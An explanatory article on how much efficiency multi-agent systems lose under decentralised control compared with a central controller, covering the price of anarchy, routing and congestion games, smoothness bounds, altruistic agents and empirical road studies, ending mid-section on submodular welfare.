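# Decentralised and centralised control in multi-agent systems: the efficiency gap between them

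## What is compared and how the gap is measured

A multi-agent system is a set of separate decision-makers, such as drivers, robots, power stations or computer programs, whose choices combine into one result. Under centralised control a single controller makes every choice, while under decentralised control each agent makes its own, usually from partial information. The decentralised result is often worse, and the efficiency gap is how far it falls short of the best result a single controller could have chosen. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists have worked out exactly how large this gap can get for many kinds of system.

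People decentralise control mostly because they have little choice. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, gives the usual reasons: the agents are too many and too spread out, they hold more information than anyone could gather in one place, and some of that information is private. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, describe a fleet of drones watching the edge of a wildfire, where each drone decides where to look using its own view and limited knowledge of its neighbours. In other systems nobody chose decentralised control, as with drivers, who pick their own routes because they are separate people with separate destinations.

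### Origins

Economists took up the problem in the 1950s. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed analysing teams first because they are a particularly simple form of organisation. Members of a team share a single goal but have different information. Control engineers met the same difficulty when they tried to split one controller into several. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed that simple linear rules, which are enough for one controller with a perfect memory, may not be optimal when two controllers know different things.

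Computer scientists came to the question through the Internet, whose users send traffic with no authority over them. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) asked how much performance is lost as a result. Earlier work had mostly compared the best possible outcome with the best one that selfish users could settle into. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst one instead because they wanted to measure the loss from a deliberate lack of coordination. They called their measure the "coordination ratio", a name later replaced by "price of anarchy", which Papadimitriou introduced in 2001.

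### The model

Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) set out the basic model in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*. Each agent $i$ of $n$ agents picks an action $a_i$ from its own finite set, and these choices form a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A function $W$ assigns each joint action a number, the system welfare $W(a)$. The centralised optimum, $a^{\text{opt}}$, is the joint action with the highest welfare. When the aim is to minimise a quantity, such as total travel time, a system cost $C(a)$ replaces $W$ and the optimum is the joint action with the lowest cost.

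Under local decision-making each agent controls only its own action, takes the actions of the others as given, and tries to raise an objective of its own, $U_i$. That objective may be the system welfare itself, or something private like a driver's own travel time. In engineered systems the designer can also write $U_i$ from scratch. The process comes to rest at a Nash equilibrium, a joint action $a^{\text{ne}}$ from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone:

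$$U_i(a^{\text{ne}}) \ge U_i(b, a_{-i}^{\text{ne}}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every action } b \text{ open to it,}$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$.

When all agents maximise $W$, an equilibrium is a local optimum. Ferguson and colleagues draw the joint actions of three agents as the cells of a cube. An equilibrium is the best cell along the three lines through it, one for each agent, and the centralised optimum is the best cell in the whole cube. If each agent has ten actions, the cube has 1,000 cells, but an equilibrium only has to be at least as good as 27 of the others.

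Equilibria are worth comparing with the optimum because simple behaviour leads to them. If all agents maximise $W$ and change their actions one at a time, every improving move raises $W$. There are finitely many joint actions, so the moves must stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to selfish agents in a congestion game, where agents choose resources whose cost depends on how many others use them, because one can define a "potential" that falls by exactly the amount by which a move lowers the moving agent's cost. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues) uses this device, which comes from Rosenthal, and shows that the moves can take time exponential in the number of agents. A guarantee about equilibria therefore doesn't limit how long agents take to reach one.

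### A two-agent covering example

In a covering problem, agents choose resources, and the system earns the value of each chosen resource once, however many agents choose it. In an example with three resources, r1 and r2 are worth 1 each and r3 is worth 0. Agent A may choose r1 or r2, and agent B may choose r1 or r3, so there are four joint actions. Both agents want to maximise the total covered value, and both know everything stated here.

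| A chooses | B chooses | Covered value | Can one agent improve it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | r1 | 1 | Yes: A moves to r2 and the value becomes 2 |
| r1 | r3 | 1 | No |
| r2 | r1 | 2 | No (this is the optimum) |
| r2 | r3 | 1 | Yes: B moves to r1 and the value becomes 2 |

Suppose A is on r1 and B is on r3. If A moves to r2, the system gains r2 but loses r1. If B moves to r1, it joins A on a resource whose value is already counted. Neither move raises the system's value above 1, so the pair is at an equilibrium with half the optimal value. To reach 2, they have to move together, A to r2 and B to r1.

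The gap remains if small changes to the values remove the ties in the example. With the ties, A could move to r2 at no loss, and B would then have a reason to move. If r2 is instead worth 0.99 and r3 is worth 0.01, neither agent can move alone from r1 and r3 without strictly lowering the value. The value there is 1.01 and the optimum is 1.99, so the ratio is still about 0.51.

### Price of anarchy and price of stability

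The price of anarchy is the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the value of the centralised optimum. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. For welfare,

$$\text{PoA} = \min_{a^{\text{ne}}} \frac{W(a^{\text{ne}})}{W(a^{\text{opt}})}, \qquad \text{PoS} = \max_{a^{\text{ne}}} \frac{W(a^{\text{ne}})}{W(a^{\text{opt}})},$$

and both numbers lie between 0 and 1. For costs the worst equilibrium is the most expensive one, so the minimum and maximum change places and both numbers are at least 1. A value of 1 means no loss in either convention. A welfare ratio of 0.5 means that the agents may get only half of what was available, and a cost ratio of 1.5 means that they may pay half as much again as they needed to. (Some authors turn the welfare ratio upside down so that it too is at least 1.) The two-agent covering example has a price of anarchy of 1/2 and a price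 of stability of 1, because the optimum is itself an equilibrium.

The smallest example with costs comes from Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou. Two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and the system cost is the load on the busier link. The optimum puts one unit on each link, at a cost of 1. If each agent picks a link by tossing a coin, neither can do better by favouring one link, so this is an equilibrium. Half the time both agents pick the same link, which then carries 2 units, so the expected cost is 1.5. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the price of anarchy for two identical links is exactly 3/2, for any number of agents and any amount of traffic from each.

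The worst equilibrium can cost far more than the best. In the network games of Anshelevich and colleagues, players who use the same connection split its cost equally. Suppose $k$ players must get from one point to another and can use either a connection that costs 1 or one that costs $k$. If all of them use the expensive one, each pays 1, and a player who switches alone to the cheap one also pays 1. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is $k$. Everyone using the cheap connection is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. The price of stability is the relevant figure if somebody can steer the agents at the start, and the price of anarchy is if nobody can. Anshelevich and colleagues have in mind a network protocol that proposes a solution to all users, each of whom may accept it or defect.

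Players may abandon even a good proposal. In another of their examples, $k$ players can share a path that costs slightly more than 1, and player $i$ also has a private path of cost $1/i$. Sharing is optimal, but player $k$ would pay slightly more than $1/k$ for a share, so that player switches to the private path. The remaining $k-1$ players then split the cost, which gives player $k-1$ the same reason to leave, and so on until all have left. The only equilibrium costs $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/k$, which is about 2.93 for ten players. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that no game of this kind has a higher price of stability.

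Most published values give the ratio for the worst problem in a class, so a typical problem may do far better. Ramaswamy and colleagues justify using the worst case because the designer has to fix the agents' rule before anyone knows which agents, resources and values it will apply to. For covering problems in which every agent maximises total covered value, they put the price of anarchy at 0.5, which the two-agent example already reaches.

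The size of the gap also depends on how outcomes are scored. Suppose drivers average 100 minutes at equilibrium and 80 at the optimum. The cost ratio is 1.25. If the same outcomes are scored as minutes saved against a 110-minute train journey, the welfare ratio is 10/30, or one third. The choice of score matters in the link model too. With $m$ identical links, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou show that no agent's own expected delay at equilibrium exceeds $2 - 1/m$ times the optimum, yet the expected load on the busiest link can grow without limit relative to the optimum as links are added.

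### Four sources of loss

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou distinguish the efficiency losses caused by lack of coordination, lack of information and lack of computing power. Lack of coordination covers two problems, conflicting interests and decisions made one at a time, which call for different remedies.

In the familiar case, the agents' interests conflict with the system's. Paccagnan's example is a ride-hailing platform, whose drivers wait in the neighbourhoods that pay them best while the operator wants some cover in every part of the city. The covering example also becomes a conflict if each agent receives the full value of the resource it chooses, even when both choose the same one. If the value of r2 is then lowered to 0.9, A prefers r1 whatever B does, and B prefers r1 to r3, so both choose r1 and the system gets 1 out of a possible 1.9. Communication between them would not help, because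 A loses 0.1 by moving and so would have to be paid or ordered to move.

In the original example the agents have no conflict, and the loss arises only because they move one at a time. If the two can talk and agree to change together, they reach the optimum and neither needs compensation.

Missing information can cause a loss even among agents who share a goal and plan together in advance. In another variant of the example, B can reach only r1 on half of the days and only r2 on the other half, and only B can see which it is that day. A controller with full information would always send A to the other resource and collect 2. A has to guess, so their best advance plan collects 1.5 on average. They could recover the remaining 0.5 only if B told A each day which resource it could reach.

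Team theory treats this situation in general, in its own terms. The information structure specifies who knows what, and when. Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, call a set of decision rules team-optimal if no other set does better under the given information structure, and person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the result by changing its own rule alone. A person-by-person optimum is a Nash equilibrium. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, point out that every team optimum is person-by-person optimal, but the reverse need not hold. Roy Radner found in 1962 that the two coincide in teams with smooth, strictly convex costs whose members cannot affect what the others observe. Ho and Chu explain that when one member's action changes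 what another sees later, estimating the state of the world and acting on it become interdependent, and the problem gets much harder.

A team problem therefore has two benchmarks, and they give different gaps. In the guessing version of the example, the pair achieves a quarter less value than a controller who sees everything, but the same value as the best rules their information allows.

The last source of loss is the planner's limited computation. Two agents with two actions each have four joint actions, but 40 such agents have more than a trillion. Clever algorithms avoid checking them all, but covering problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Paccagnan reports that a greedy algorithm, which makes the choices one after another, guarantees half of the optimal value, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction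 $1 - 1/e$, about 63 percent, unless P = NP (which almost all computer scientists think is false). The planner's task is no easier when information is missing. John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that finding the best rules for a team is also NP-hard in general, as *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts.

The centralised optimum is a benchmark that a real central controller may also fail to reach. A decentralised rule that guarantees 63 percent of the optimum on covering problems can fall as much as 37 points short of it, but that guarantee matches the best that any fast central algorithm can offer.

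## The loss when agents pursue their own interests

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example of conflicting interests in 1920. Two roads join two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers uses it, so it is quicker than the wide one unless everybody is on it. There are so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects the traffic.

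A driver never loses by taking the narrow road. At equilibrium everyone is therefore on it, and everyone travels for an hour. A controller would send only some of them that way. If a share $x$ takes the narrow road, the average travel time is

$$x \cdot x + (1 - x) \cdot 1,$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

The controller's solution makes nobody worse off. Half of the drivers travel for 30 minutes instead of an hour, and the other half still travel for an hour. It isn't an equilibrium, because anyone on the wide road could save 30 minutes by switching. A driver who joins the narrow road spends $x$ hours on it and adds $x$ hours in total to the other drivers' travel time. The driver therefore adds $2x$ hours of travel, compared with 1 hour on the wide road, and the two are equal when half of the drivers are on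 the narrow road. Drivers who consider only their own $x$ hours keep joining until $x$ is 1. A toll equal to the delay that each driver causes would stop them at one half. Drivers who cared about the total delay would also stop there, although in games with a few large agents such altruism can make the result worse.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if delays are linear and there are very many small agents, the total travel time under selfish routing is at most 4/3 of the optimum, the ratio in Pigou's two-road example. Linear delays mean that each road takes $ax + b$ hours for some fixed, non-negative $a$ and $b$. The bound holds for networks of any size, with any number of origins and destinations.

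Dietrich Braess found another network that reaches this limit in 1968. Half of the drivers go from $s$ to $t$ through $v$, and half go through $w$. Each route has one wide road that takes an hour and one narrow road that takes $x$ hours, so every trip lasts an hour and a half, which is the optimum. A shortcut that takes no time is then built from $v$ to $w$, connecting the two narrow roads. No driver loses by taking a narrow road instead of a wide one, so all of them use both narrow roads and the shortcut. This lengthens every trip to two hours, 4/3 of the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos also describe a mechanical version, in which a weight hangs from an arrangement of strings and springs and rises when someone cuts a taut string.

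The loss is greater when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If the narrow road takes $x^4$ hours, all drivers still choose it and travel for an hour, but a controller who keeps a third of them off it brings the average down to about 28 minutes. The ratio between the two averages is 2.151, the worst possible for delays of this degree. As the power grows, the ratio grows without limit, because a controller can move a small share of the drivers to the wide road and leave the rest with almost no delay. For delays of any shape, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the total travel time of selfish drivers is at most that of twice as many drivers routed optimally.

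Spare capacity also limits the damage. Roughgarden's lecture slides *The Price of Anarchy* show that if every link in a network has a fraction $\beta$ of its capacity unused, delay under selfish routing is at most $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\sqrt{\beta})$ times the optimum. He concludes that 10 percent spare capacity is enough for near-optimal routing. That is generous, since the bound is about 2.1 at 10 percent and about 1.2 at 50 percent.

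### The smoothness argument

Many systems have a few large agents, such as firms that each send a whole fleet down one route. Each agent's move changes the traffic, and the limit for linear delays rises from 4/3 to 5/2. The proof has three short steps. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many earlier proofs about other games follow the same steps, which he called a smoothness argument.

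Let $C_i(a)$ be agent $i$'s own cost under the joint action $a$, and let the system cost $C(a)$ be the sum of these costs. At an equilibrium no agent gains by switching alone to the action it would take in the optimum. Adding up this condition over all agents gives

$$C(a^{\text{ne}}) = \sum_i C_i(a^{\text{ne}}) \le \sum_i C_i(a_i^{\text{opt}}, a_{-i}^{\text{ne}}).$$

Each term on the right is the cost to one agent of playing its part of the optimum while all the others stay where they are. These mixed situations never occur together, so the next step is to bound their sum by costs that do mean something. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for every two joint actions $a$ and $a'$,

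$$\sum_i C_i(a'_i, a_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(a') + \mu\, C(a).$$

Small values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ mean that agents can't get in each other's way very much. The last step puts the equilibrium in place of $a$ and the optimum in place of $a'$, so that

$$C(a^{\text{ne}}) \le \lambda\, C(a^{\text{opt}}) + \mu\, C(a^{\text{ne}}).$$

If $\mu$ is below 1, moving the last term to the left and dividing gives a price of anarchy of at most $\lambda / (1 - \mu)$.

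For a congestion game with linear costs, suppose that resource $e$ costs each of its users $a_e x + b_e$ when $x$ agents use it. Let $x_e$ be the number of users at equilibrium and $x_e^*$ the number in the optimum. An agent that switches to $e$ finds at most $x_e + 1$ users there, including itself, and $x_e^*$ agents consider this switch. The sum of the mixed costs is therefore at most

$$\sum_e \left(a_e (x_e + 1) + b_e\right) x_e^*.$$

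The difficult part is the product $x_e^*(x_e + 1)$, because it multiplies a number from the optimum by a number from the equilibrium. For whole numbers $y$ and $z$ that are not negative,

$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3} y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3} z^2.$$

Setting $y = x_e^*$ and $z = x_e$ in this inequality separates the terms in $x_e^*$ from those in $x_e$. When weighted by $a_e$, the squared terms give the system cost, since $x$ users who each incur a cost of $a_e x$ have a total cost of $a_e x^2$. The same coefficients also cover the constant costs $b_e$. The game is therefore smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, and the price of anarchy is at most $(5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2$.

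The "+1" in the product is the large agent's own effect on the traffic. With very many tiny agents it disappears, and the simpler inequality $yz \le y^2 + z^2/4$ is enough. It gives $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/4$, which again lead to 4/3.

For agents of equal size, 5/2 is the best possible general bound. *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005) gives an example with three towns, U, V and W, and four drivers. On the roads from U to V, from U to W, and in each direction between V and W, a trip takes one minute for each driver using the road. The roads back into U take no time.

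| Trip | Optimal route and time | Equilibrium route and time | Time after switching alone to the direct road |
|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | Direct, 1 | Through W, 3 | 3 |
| U to W | Direct, 1 | Through V, 3 | 3 |
| V to W | Direct, 1 | Through U, 2 | 2 |
| W to V | Direct, 1 | Through U, 2 | 2 |

The drivers spend 10 minutes in total at equilibrium and 4 in the optimum. Every road that takes time has one driver in the optimum and one or two at equilibrium. The inequality in the proof holds with equality for these numbers, so the example reaches the bound exactly.

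In *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias independently proved the same bound and gave an example in which each agent's cost is 5 at equilibrium and 2 in the optimum. Awerbuch and colleagues found that the bound rises to about 2.618 when agents differ in size. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also showed that the ratio can grow with the square root of the number of agents if the system cost is the worst-off agent's cost instead of the total.

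Starting the agents at a good equilibrium reduces the loss but does not remove it. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, proved that the best equilibrium of a linear congestion game costs at most 1.6 times the optimum, and that in some games it costs 1.577 times the optimum.

The same argument works outside traffic. When agents seek high payoffs instead of low costs, it guarantees at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the optimal welfare. Roughgarden applies a slightly relaxed version to auctions that sell many goods at once, each to its highest bidder at the second-highest bid. If an additional good is worth less to a bidder who already has others, and nobody bids more for a set of goods than it is worth to them, the equilibrium allocation achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. Other versions cover groups of agents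 that change their strategies together.

### Agents that learn instead of settling

A bound on equilibria is of little use if agents never reach one, and reaching one can take a very long time. The smoothness argument largely avoids this problem because it requires only that, at equilibrium, no agent would gain by switching to one fixed action, its part in the optimum. The smoothness inequality itself holds for every joint action, not only equilibria.

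Suppose agents play the same game many times and adjust their choices. An agent has low regret if its average cost ends up close to the average cost of repeating the best single action throughout, with the others behaving as they did. Simple learning rules guarantee an agent low regret without coordination with the others. An agent could have repeated its part in the optimum, so the first step of the proof still holds on average, up to an error that shrinks with time. The second step holds in every round. The average system cost is therefore at most 5/2 times the optimum plus a vanishing error, even if the agents' choices never settle.

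The 5/2 bound also holds when agents' actions are correlated. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and privately tells each agent its part, and no agent gains by ignoring the advice. The weaker coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing the advice. The bound follows from averaging the three steps over the mediator's draw. Under low-regret play, the distribution of joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria as the rounds accumulate.

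Roughgarden's example shows how such play can differ from an equilibrium. Four agents choose among six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its resource. At any equilibrium without randomness, they all choose different resources and each has a cost of 1. They could instead keep cycling through the outcomes in which they occupy either the three even resources or the three odd ones, with two agents on one of the three and one on each of the others. Each agent's average cost is then 1.5, and it would have been the same if the agent had stuck to any single resource. No agent therefore has any regret, even though the average cost is 50% higher than necessary.

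A bound also holds when agents only approximately minimise their own costs. For linear congestion games, it rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 if each agent's cost is at most 10 percent higher than it would be after its best switch.

Because of this robustness, a smoothness argument cannot prove some true bounds. If each agent picks one of several parallel links and delays are linear, the worst equilibrium without randomness has 4/3 of the optimal total delay. A smoothness bound would also have to cover equilibria in which agents randomise, and these can have a higher total delay, so it cannot be as low as 4/3. The proofs of 4/3 use other facts about equilibria, so they do not guarantee the bound for agents that are still learning.

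### Worst cases and real roads

A common objection is that these limits come from networks designed to perform badly. In Pigou's example, the ratio reaches 4/3 only when the delays match the amount of traffic. Suppose one unit of traffic is the number of drivers that makes the narrow road take an hour. With half a unit or less, a controller would also put everyone on the narrow road, so the ratio is exactly 1. It peaks at 4/3 with one unit. With ten units, the total time is 10 at equilibrium and 9.75 in the optimum, a difference of under 3 percent.

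Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) proved in *When is selfish routing bad?* that if delays are polynomials, the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic, for any network and any number of origins and destinations. The ratio can still be 4/3 at any amount of traffic, but the network where this happens depends on the amount. The result does not hold for all delays. They also constructed a network of three parallel links, with smooth and convex delays whose growth keeps fluctuating at every scale, in which the ratio stays clearly above 1 at every level of traffic.

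They then computed the ratio for the main roads of Sioux Falls, a standard test case in transport research. The model has 528 origin-destination pairs, with five possible routes for each, and delays on most roads grow with the fourth power of traffic. As traffic increases, the ratio stays at exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, then rises and falls back towards 1. At the city's median traffic of about 360,000 trips an hour, it is roughly 1.005, a loss of about 0.5%. The worst case for delays of this kind is 2.151, a loss of about 115%.

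A low ratio does not mean that traffic flows well. In Pigou's example with ten units of drivers, nearly everyone takes the slow road whether or not a controller assigns the routes, so the controller can improve little. In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) criticise the price of anarchy as a measure of a road network for this reason, since a city in permanent gridlock could have a perfect ratio of 1.

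For their own study, Monnot and colleagues used the morning trips to school of 15,875 students in Singapore, who carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. Computing the optimum would have required the delay function of every road and the destination of every traveller, so they compared each recorded time with the time that Google's directions service gave for the same trip in light traffic. No controller could make the trips faster than that, so dividing the recorded times by these reference times gives an upper limit on the price of anarchy. This ratio, which they call the "stress of catastrophe", was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars.

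The ratio of 1.86 for car trips is compatible with a price of anarchy near 1 or well above 4/3, because much of the delay on a busy road would remain under any controller. The overall figure is lower partly because 57 percent of the students went by bus or train. It also holds only if the controller leaves each student's means of transport unchanged. In light traffic, car trips took about 12 minutes on average and public transport trips 28, although the distances were similar.

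*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), an earlier version of the study, put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. The upper limit rose to 1.34 within a year on data from the same experiment, which suggests that it depends heavily on the reference times.

The students' behaviour was consistent but not optimal. About 94 percent of those who always used the same means of transport also always took the same route. Monnot and colleagues compared each student with the fastest one who lived within roughly 400 metres, left at about the same time and travelled to the same school by the same means. The slower students lost a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds and a mean of 6 minutes, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. Some of that difference is noise, but some of the inefficiency on real roads probably comes from people who haven't found the quickest route, whereas the price of anarchy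 assumes that everyone has.

Monnot and colleagues cite a higher estimate, an average of about 1.5, from research that inferred drivers' demands and delays from measured speeds on part of the eastern Massachusetts road network. Real road networks seem to stay below the worst case for realistic delays, but a loss of half a percent in one model and about 50 percent in the Massachusetts research are too far apart to support a single typical value.

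### Autonomous vehicles

Drivers in these models choose a route once. Autonomous vehicles also have to merge, overtake and keep their distance, and they may weigh one another unequally. For example, a car may give much more weight to a lorry than the lorry gives to the car. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models each vehicle as an agent that steers using only its own position and speed. Each vehicle's cost function has a private part, such as effort and distance from its target, and a part that penalises closeness to other vehicles. A weight $\lambda_{ij}$ sets how heavily vehicle $i$ is penalised for being near vehicle $j$.

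If the weights are symmetric, so that $\lambda_{ij} = \lambda_{ji}$, the game has an exact potential, as congestion games do. With asymmetric weights it may not, so Hu and colleagues use a function whose change, when one vehicle changes its policy, matches the change in that vehicle's cost to within an error $\alpha$. When the vehicles' policies together minimise this function, no vehicle can lower its cost by more than $\alpha$ by changing its policy alone. The error grows with the length of the journey and the asymmetry of the weights. Rescaling each vehicle's costs can reduce it, sometimes to zero.

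They measure the loss by an inefficiency ratio, the total cost of the chosen policies divided by the lowest total cost possible with full cooperation. They proved that this ratio is at most 2 for symmetric weights. The total cost counts the discomfort of every close pair twice, once for each vehicle, while the potential counts it once. Both count the private costs once. So if no cost is negative, the total cost is between one and two times the potential, and the policies with the lowest potential cost at most twice as much as the best ones.

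The guarantee weakens as the weights become less equal. With two vehicles, if one gives the other three times as much weight as it receives in return, the bound rises from 2 to 4. The bound also covers only the equilibrium that minimises the potential, so it is closer to the price of stability than to the price of anarchy. Someone has to compute that equilibrium and give every vehicle its policy. Hu and colleagues did this with neural networks in simulations of up to 30 vehicles, including collision avoidance, lane changes and priority at crossings. The factor of 2 is a proved upper bound, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

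The planner in this ratio's cooperative benchmark chooses every vehicle's policy, but each policy responds only to that vehicle's own position and speed. A controller that could see all the vehicles and react to them together might do better, and the inefficiency ratio does not measure that part of the gap.

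## The loss that remains when agents share one goal

Agents that all minimise the system cost can still miss the optimum, so conflicting interests do not cause the whole gap. Such agents reach the optimum in Pigou's example, but with a few large agents the worst outcome can be worse than when each minimises its own cost. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, found that in congestion games with linear costs the price of anarchy rises from 2.5 to 3 when every agent minimises the total cost instead of its own.

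Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, describe the steps in between with a number $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Each agent minimises $1-\alpha$ times its own cost plus $\alpha$ times the system cost. If all agents have the same $\alpha$, the price of anarchy is exactly

$$\frac{5 + 4\alpha}{2 + \alpha},$$

which is 2.5 for selfish agents, 2.8 for agents halfway between and 3 for agents that care only about the system.

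### An equilibrium that selfish agents would leave

An example from Chen and colleagues reaches the ratio of 3 with three agents and six resources. Each agent using H1, H2 or H3 incurs a penalty of $2x$, where $x$ is the number of agents using that resource. The penalty on G1, G2 and G3 is $x$. Each agent has a short option and a long option, which are {H1, G1} and {H2, H3, G2} for agent 1, {H2, G2} and {H3, H1, G3} for agent 2, and {H3, G3} and {H1, H2, G1} for agent 3.

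| | All on long options | Agent 1 alone switches to short | All on short options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's cost | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent 2's cost | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Agent 3's cost | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| System cost | 27 | 27 | 9 |

Suppose all three agents are on their long options. If agent 1 were selfish, it would switch and save 1. Agent 2 could then cut its cost from 9 to 5 by switching, and agent 3 from 10 to 3, which would bring them to the optimum. If agent 1 instead minimises the system cost, it has no reason to switch, because agent 3's cost would rise by the 1 that agent 1 saves and the total would not change. The other two have no reason to switch either, so the agents stay at three times the optimal cost. The result does not depend on this tie. If the G resources cost $1.01x$ instead of $x$, switching alone strictly raises the system cost, and the ratio is still 2.99.

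Agents that share the system's goal are more reluctant to move than selfish agents because they also count the crowding they cause for others. Suppose each resource costs each of its $x$ users $x$, and so adds $x^2$ to the system cost. A selfish agent moving between two resources with $x$ users each saves $x$ by leaving the first and incurs $x+1$ by joining the second. An altruistic agent, which minimises the system cost, counts a saving of $2x-1$ and an added cost of $2x+1$ for the same move. With two users on each resource, the cost of joining exceeds the saving from leaving by 50 percent for the selfish agent and 67 percent for the altruistic one. The altruistic agent's reluctance is right for a single move in isolation, but in the example it blocks the first of three moves that together would cut the system cost by two thirds.

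The same quantities show that the ratio can never exceed 3. Let $x_e$ be the number of users of resource $e$ at equilibrium and $y_e$ the number in the optimum. No agent can lower the system cost by switching alone to its part in the optimum. Adding this condition over all agents gives

$$\sum_e (2x_e - 1)\,x_e \le \sum_e (2x_e + 1)\,y_e,$$

which rearranges to

$$\sum_e x_e^2 \le \sum_e \left(2x_e y_e + y_e + x_e - x_e^2\right).$$

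Each term on the right is at most $3y_e^2$, because the difference between the two is

$$(x_e - y_e)(x_e - y_e - 1) + 2y_e(y_e - 1).$$

Each part is a product of two consecutive integers, so neither can be negative. The equilibrium therefore costs at most three times the optimum. Chen and colleagues show that every linear congestion game reduces to resources of this kind.

With very many tiny agents, the reluctance to switch disappears, since leaving and joining a resource both change the system cost at the rate $2x$. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy for linear delays then falls from 4/3 to 1 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The same is true for large agents that each pick one resource from the same list, as long as they don't randomise. If they do, an equilibrium can still cost nearly twice the optimum, however altruistic they are.

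Altruism does more harm when delays rise more steeply with traffic. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) computes the price of anarchy when each driver pays a toll equal to the delay it causes to others, which gives drivers the same incentives as a common goal. The toll raises the price of anarchy from 9.58 to 13 for quadratic delays, and from about 268 to 391 for delays that grow with the fourth power of traffic. These are worst cases over all networks, and the worst network may differ with the number of drivers. On a fixed network, the same toll becomes optimal as the number of drivers grows.

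The loss is most extreme when players share costs. In the first section's network game, where $k$ players share the cost of a connection, the worst equilibrium cost $k$ times the optimum. Suppose instead that every player minimises the total cost, and that the cheap connection costs 1 and the expensive one 1,000. If all the players use the expensive connection, one who switches alone adds 1 to the total, because the others still pay 1,000. Nobody switches, so the total stays at 1,000 times the optimum. The expensive connection could cost any amount, so the price of anarchy has no limit.

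Altruism improves the best equilibrium. Chen and colleagues explain that more joint actions are stable when agents are altruistic, both good and bad ones. In the other network example, where selfish players left a shared path one after another, players who minimised the total would all stay on it. For linear congestion games, the price of stability falls from $1 + 1/\sqrt{3}$, about 1.58, to 1.

### Local optima

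When all agents share one goal, the optimal joint action is always an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it by changing its own action. The price of stability is therefore 1. The agents may still settle on a worse equilibrium, because each tests only changes to its own action.

One can picture two agents steering a walker on a hillside whose height represents the system welfare, with one agent controlling the walker's east-west position and the other the north-south position. On a sharp ridge that climbs to the north-east, a step by either agent alone leads down the side, so the walker stops, even though the agents could climb further by stepping together. On a smooth, rounded hill, the walker cannot get stuck below the summit, because only the summit is level in both directions. This is the intuition behind Radner's result for teams with smooth, strictly convex costs. When agents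 choose between separate options, as in all the examples so far, they may get stuck below the best joint choice.

Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, conclude from the rise in the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 3 that much of the inefficiency in congestion games comes from local decision-making itself, not only from misaligned objectives. They also note that even the best objective for agents who decide alone leaves a price of anarchy of about 2.012.

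### Why diminishing returns guarantee one half

Agents that share a goal can still reach an equilibrium with an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal welfare. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both want to maximise welfare, which is 10 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. If both choose B, an agent that switches alone lowers welfare from 4 to 0, so this is an equilibrium with 40 percent of the optimum. If welfare when both choose B were 0.01 instead of 4, this would still be an equilibrium, but with a thousandth of the optimum.

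The problem in this game is that the agents' contributions depend on each other. The first agent to choose A adds nothing, and the second adds 10. In many systems, later contributions instead add less, as when a second camera is pointed at the same spot as the first. Welfare functions with this property are submodular, meaning that adding something to a small collection raises the welfare by at least as much as adding it to a larger collection that contains the small one. A function is monotone if adding something never lowers the welfare.

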